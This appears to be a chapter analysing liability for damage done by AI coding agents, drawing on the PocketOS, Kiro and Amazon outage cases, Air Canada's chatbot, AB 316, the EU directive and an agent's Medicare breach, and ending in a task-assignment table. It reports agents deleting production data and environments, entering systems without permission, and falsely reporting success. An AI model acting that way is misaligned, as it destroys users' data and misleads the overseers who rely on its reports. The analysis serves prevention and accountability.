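The team can turn the incident into a test by keeping the stand-in archive from the replay, with one job finished and one still running, and giving the agent the original request. The agent passes if every invoice missing from the original folder is in the archive, whatever it reports. The team should change the job numbers and filenames between runs, so that the agent needs more than an instruction about job 71 to pass.

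The test also needs a version in which the copy has finished and the agent should delete the originals. Otherwise an agent that never deletes anything would get a perfect score. The team should run both versions many times, and again whenever it changes the model or the harness. Even many passes cannot rule out a rare failure, so the delay on deletions should stay in place.

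## Deciding who answers for the damage

An incident report can identify the decisive step without settling who should pay for the harm. "Responsible" has at least four meanings, and each may apply to a different party. A party causes harm if the harm would not have happened without its action. It is at fault if it took less care than it should have. It owes compensation if the law or a contract requires it to pay, even if it was not at fault. It may also have to explain what happened, and this duty falls most naturally on whoever holds the records.

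At PocketOS, the agent's request caused the deletion. PocketOS had left a powerful token on the machine, and Railway had deleted the volume at once and gave its customer no way to undo this, so both companies may have been at fault. The car-rental firms had bought their software from PocketOS and would normally claim against it, even if Railway was mostly to blame. Only Railway could say whether a copy of the data still existed. Nobody can collect money from the agent, so any compensation has to come from a person or a company.

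### What each party could have known and prevented

| Party | What it could have known | What it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| User | What the task requires and which data are irreplaceable | Vague instructions, unread plans, stray tokens |
| Employer | Which credentials its staff hold and how carefully they review | Excessive access, and targets that reward speed over checking |
| Maker of the agent product | How often users approve prompts without reading them | Destructive commands that the harness could hold back |
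| Model developer | How often the model guesses or reports false success in tests | Habits that better training could reduce |
| Infrastructure provider | What each token allows and what each deletion destroys | Instant, permanent deletion |

No party has all the relevant information. Anthropic can measure how often Claude guesses, but it could not have known about the token in PocketOS's files. Railway knew what the token could do but not what the user had asked for.

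One party can also have several roles. A freelance developer is both user and employer. In the dispute over Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, Amazon employed the engineer, made the agent and ran the cloud service that failed.

### The Kiro dispute

The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* (2026) describes a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 to a system that customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, use to explore their costs. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had allowed Kiro, an Amazon AI tool, to make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required for such changes.

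Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It described the event as a brief interruption to one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

| Question | Financial Times | Amazon | What the record settles |
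|---|---|---|---|
| Was Kiro involved? | Yes | Yes, but by "coincidence" | Agreed |
| Was the engineer's access too broad? | Tools had the same access as their users | Yes, "broader permissions than expected" | Agreed |
| Did Kiro choose to delete the environment? | Yes | No direct answer | Not denied, but no public log |
| How long did it last? | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure | Open |
| Did a second AI-related outage hit AWS? | Yes, involving Amazon Q Developer | "Entirely false" | Open |

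Amazon first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later denied that a second event had affected AWS at all. Both statements could be true if the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon. An internal post-mortem might show how long the December interruption lasted and what part Kiro played in it.

The two explanations of the December event are compatible. The misconfigured role allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and Kiro decided to do so. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but that does not show that a person would have chosen to. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

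Even if user error were the whole explanation, Amazon would still be responsible, because the user was its engineer and the role was part of its system. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses the company of cutting staff, pressing the remaining employees to use AI, and then blaming them for supervising it badly. The Financial Times reports that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. By setting that target, Amazon affected how much unreviewed work reaches production, though the target does not prove that anyone skipped a check.

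Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that it considered the missing second approval part of the problem. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

### Amazon's outages of March 2026

In early March a series of outages hit Amazon's shopping site, which is separate from AWS. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which blocked checkout for six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes an internal briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". According to Roytburg, the newspaper also saw a later version of the note without that reference.

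Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that one, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems should have stopped one engineer's mistake from spreading so far. Weak safeguards did enlarge the damage, but Amazon's description leaves out the tool's wrong advice, which led to the engineer's mistake.

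According to internal documents obtained by Business Insider and summarised by NDTV, Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March, to which its Q tool had contributed. It lost another 6.3 million in an outage on 5 March, after somebody deployed a change without the formal approval process. If these figures are right, the outage linked to AI accounted for less than 2% of the orders lost in the two, and the outage that followed the unapproved change accounted for the rest.

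Reports also conflict about Amazon's approval rules. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this, both in its own statement and in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. Documents summarised by NDTV describe a different rule, a 90-day requirement that two people review changes to about 335 critical systems. This is consistent with Amazon's denial if the rule applies to all code, whether or not AI was used. Such a rule would also have covered the 5 March change, which a rule for AI-assisted changes might have missed.

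### Two founders, two answers

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane called the PocketOS data loss "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". He had paid for what he considered the best model available and written explicit safety rules. Cursor's documentation advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from destroying production, and Railway sold backups that disappeared along with the original data. He contacted lawyers and put off discussing the model developer's share of the blame until a later article.

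Alexey Grigorev of DataTalks.Club wrote on his blog alexeyondata, "This incident was my fault". He blamed himself for delegating Terraform commands, trusting backups he had never fully tested and making the database too easy to delete. He told Rootly that Claude was not to blame, because he had seen the destroy command and let it run. But he also said he would not have run that command after unpacking the production state file if he had been working by hand, so by his account the agent helped cause the loss.

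Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, taught Terraform, had overruled the agent's advice and had turned off its permission prompts. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, did not know what the token could do. The evidence therefore supports putting more of the blame on the user at DataTalks.Club than at PocketOS.

There is a good case for holding users responsible, since they save time by delegating and know which data they most need to protect. If suppliers paid for every loss, users would have less reason to keep backups, and careful customers would pay higher prices to cover careless ones. The case is weaker when the user had no practical way to discover the danger.

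Employers decide how much access the agent gets, how quickly staff must work and who reviews the result. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an anonymous Amazon engineer says people had become so reliant on AI that they had stopped reviewing code. If a whole department stops reviewing code, disciplining the one person whose change failed will not fix the problem.

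The maker of the agent product controls the harness and decides what to promise. A customer who reads that the product stops destructive commands may reasonably take fewer precautions, so the maker should bear more of the loss when the product doesn't stop one. Crane told Leib, "I thought we were protected" (*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026).

Only the model developer can retrain the model, and it can observe patterns across many customers that no single customer would notice. But a guess that is harmless in a sandbox can be disastrous when the model has access to a production token, and the developer has little control over where the model runs or what it can access.

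The main argument for holding the infrastructure provider responsible is that it can protect every customer from every kind of agent with one change. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token caused the event. But Railway already delayed deletions made in its dashboard, and the same delay would have let Crane undo this one, no matter what had sent the request.

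A test from US negligence law helps to compare these arguments. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the loss L:

B < P × L.

Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of losing a database worth $100,000, an expected loss of $1,000. Daily copies with another provider cost $25 a year to store and $400 in staff time to test. If they would prevent the whole loss, skipping them is careless. A provider that could protect thousands of such databases with a short delay is also careless if it leaves the delay out, even if the company skipped its copies. At PocketOS, both omissions contributed, but Railway's seems more serious because it had already built the safeguard.

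Slow recovery can add to the harm. Cooper said his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, but Crane had already waited more than a day. Faster escalation within Railway might have spared the rental firms much of the disruption.

### What the law covers

Ordinary contract and negligence law will decide most claims over an agent's mistakes. A few legal texts deal more directly with automated systems, but none gives a business a simple right to compensation for lost data.

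| Text | What it covers | Does lost business data count? |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Canada, 2024) | False information from a company's chatbot | The case did not raise the question |
| AB 316 (California) | One defence in civil suits over harm from AI | Possibly, but the claim must rest on other law |
| Directive 2024/2853 (EU) | Individuals' claims over defective products, including software | No |
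| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and E-SIGN Act (US) | Contracts that software makes | No, they concern whether the contract binds |

#### A company's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot wrote that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. The policy on another page of the airline's website did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied, but got no refund.

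In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's misleading answer as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one page against another.

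The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never supplied them, so the tribunal did not decide whether suitable terms would have protected the airline.

Business Law Today notes that this ruling did not come from a court, and other tribunals do not have to follow it. It also concerned advice to a consumer, not an action on a computer system. Its reasoning could still help a customer who relied on a false completion report from a company's support agent. A software professional might find it harder to show reasonable reliance, especially if the product came with a warning to check its work.

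#### California's limit on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added a section to the state's Civil Code that took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, these defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of anyone else.

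The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It removes an excuse but does not automatically make anyone liable. The injured party still needs a legal basis for a claim, such as the state's general negligence rule. According to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *AB 316*, that rule makes people responsible for harm caused by their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured party's own carelessness caused it.

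If a rental firm had sued PocketOS in California under this law, PocketOS could not have defended itself by saying that the agent acted by itself, but it could have argued that Railway was mostly at fault. Railway might have been free to blame the agent's autonomy, because Railway had not developed, modified or used that AI. Amazon could still have argued, as it did about the Kiro disruption, that a person's configuration was to blame and not the agent.

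The section does not restrict the kind of harm, so it could apply to a suit over lost business data. The underlying claim is harder to establish, because US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, particularly when the parties have a contract. Whether deleted data counts as damaged property can also depend on the court and the facts.

#### Defective products in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

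Only natural persons can claim, and the directive covers destroyed or corrupted data only if the data had no professional use. A person whose defective agent destroys family photographs may have a claim, but PocketOS would not. The directive's preamble also excludes data with both private and professional uses, so the directive would not cover William Baude's lecture notes even if he taught in Europe. Under the preamble, losing data does not automatically count as a financial loss if the owner can retrieve it free of charge, for example from a backup.

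For claims the directive does cover, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The company can try to rebut that presumption, but it may struggle to do so if its harness kept no usable log.

#### Contracts that an agent makes

An agent can also cause a loss by buying something. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as an automated means of acting or responding without a person's review. Two such agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions. Under the official commentary, the program is a tool, and the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results.

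The federal E-SIGN Act similarly prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The user may therefore have a defence if a thief used the agent or the other side knew that the agent had no authority. A user who gave the agent a working credential and a broad request has a weaker defence.

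In the Azure case, the developer had asked for infrastructure, so these rules would probably not cancel the bill just because the agent chose an expensive database. The Uniform Act lets an individual undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to correct the mistake. It gives no such right to someone whose own agent made the mistake, so a refund would depend on ordinary contract law or the provider's goodwill.

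### How supplier terms shift the risk

Contracts often matter more than any of these texts. Standard terms for software and cloud services commonly disclaim any guarantee that the service will be error-free. Many exclude compensation for lost data and profits, limit other claims to the fees from the past 12 months, and make the customer responsible for all activity under its credentials.

Suppose a booking company pays $500 a month for a coding agent and $800 a month for hosting. The agent destroys data worth $100,000, and a court assigns 40% of the fault to the company, 35% to the hosting provider and 25% to the agent's maker. Without limits on liability, the company would recover $60,000. If each supplier's contract caps its liability at a year's fees, the company recovers at most $9,600 from the provider and $6,000 from the maker, or $15,600 in total. If the contracts exclude liability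 for lost data, it may recover nothing.

Suppliers have a reasonable argument for such limits. A supplier that charges $800 a month can't tell whether a customer's database is worth $1,000 or $10 million, and unlimited liability would raise the price for everyone. The customer knows the value and can insure the data or back it up. But a low cap gives the supplier less reason to fix a danger that only it can see.

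A supplier's liability cap limits what the booking company can recover from the supplier, but not necessarily what the booking company's customers can claim from it. A company in PocketOS's position can therefore owe more than it can recover, unless its own terms contain a similar limit.

The law restricts some of these terms. The EU directive bars contracts from limiting an injured person's rights under it. California's Civil Code does not let a party exempt itself from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. Neither rule is likely to help a business that lost data through an ordinary mistake.

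### Telling the people affected

A contract can require a supplier to report an incident to its customer, but an agent may also harm somebody who has no contract with the supplier. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

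During those months, the government could not investigate the access, close the route or decide whether to warn patients. The severity of the breach is therefore a poor guide to how soon to tell the affected party, because that party often knows best what the data contain and who might be harmed.

Australia's Privacy Act requires an organisation that holds personal information to notify the regulator and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause serious harm. If it only suspects such a breach, it must take reasonable steps to finish assessing it within 30 days. But an organisation can't start assessing a breach until it has reason to suspect one, and when somebody else's agent gets into its systems, the agent's operator may be the only party that knows.

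Whether OpenAI broke a legal duty depends partly on what information the agent obtained, whether OpenAI then held it, and how likely serious harm was. The dates do not show whether OpenAI knew about the breach in June and waited to disclose it or discovered it later. A company needs a stricter disclosure rule if it waited, and better monitoring if it discovered the breach late.

European data protection law offers a useful model for contracts. A company that processes personal data for another company must tell that company about a breach without undue delay, and the company in charge of the data normally has 72 hours after learning of a reportable breach to notify the regulator. An operator could adopt a similar rule for outsiders and promptly tell a system's owner if its agent enters the system without permission, before the operator has finished investigating. The first notice needs only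 the time, the account or address that the agent used, the data it may have reached, and a person to contact.

### Dividing the tasks before deployment

The same booking company could assign the work as follows before it lets the agent maintain its database. The developer who gives the agent its tasks is the user.

| Task | Who does it | Evidence before work starts |
|---|---|---|
| State each task and the change it should make | Developer | A written request with the expected targets |
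| Approve changes to production | A second engineer, with a named deputy | A trial request that shows the real targets |
| Issue and revoke credentials | Employer's head of operations | A failed attempt to delete production with the agent's token |
| Keep an outside copy and practise restoring it | Employer's head of operations | The date and duration of the last successful restore |
| Run permission checks and export transcripts | Maker of the agent product | A blocked test command and a complete sample log |
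| Publish known failures and announce model changes | Model developer | Current test results and a notice address |
| Delay deletions and explain what they remove | Infrastructure provider | A test database deleted and recovered |
| Tell customers about an incident | Employer's managing director | A contact list and a draft notice |
| Cover losses above the suppliers' limits | Employer | Insurance terms that include mistakes by AI agents |

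The table assigns work, not legal liability. A court may divide the fault differently, and suppliers are bound only by their agreements and the law. A small customer usually can't negotiate suppliers' terms, so it should check that the contract covers each task assigned to a supplier and test whether the supplier performs it in practice. If the provider offers no delay on deletions, for example, the company must take on that task, and it can deny the agent permission to delete. If nobody can perform a task the work depends on, the agent should not have access to production.

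Each internal task needs one named person with the power to do it. The second engineer must be able to reject a change without missing the employer's deadline, and the head of operations must be able to revoke a token at night.

The company can then rehearse an incident on a test copy. In the rehearsal, the agent deletes a bookings table at four on a Friday afternoon and reports that the cleanup succeeded. The developer has to notice the missing table, the head of operations has to revoke the token and restore the data, and the managing director has to decide which customers to tell. If the only person who can reach the backup has gone home, the company should appoint a deputy and repeat the exercise before giving the agent access.
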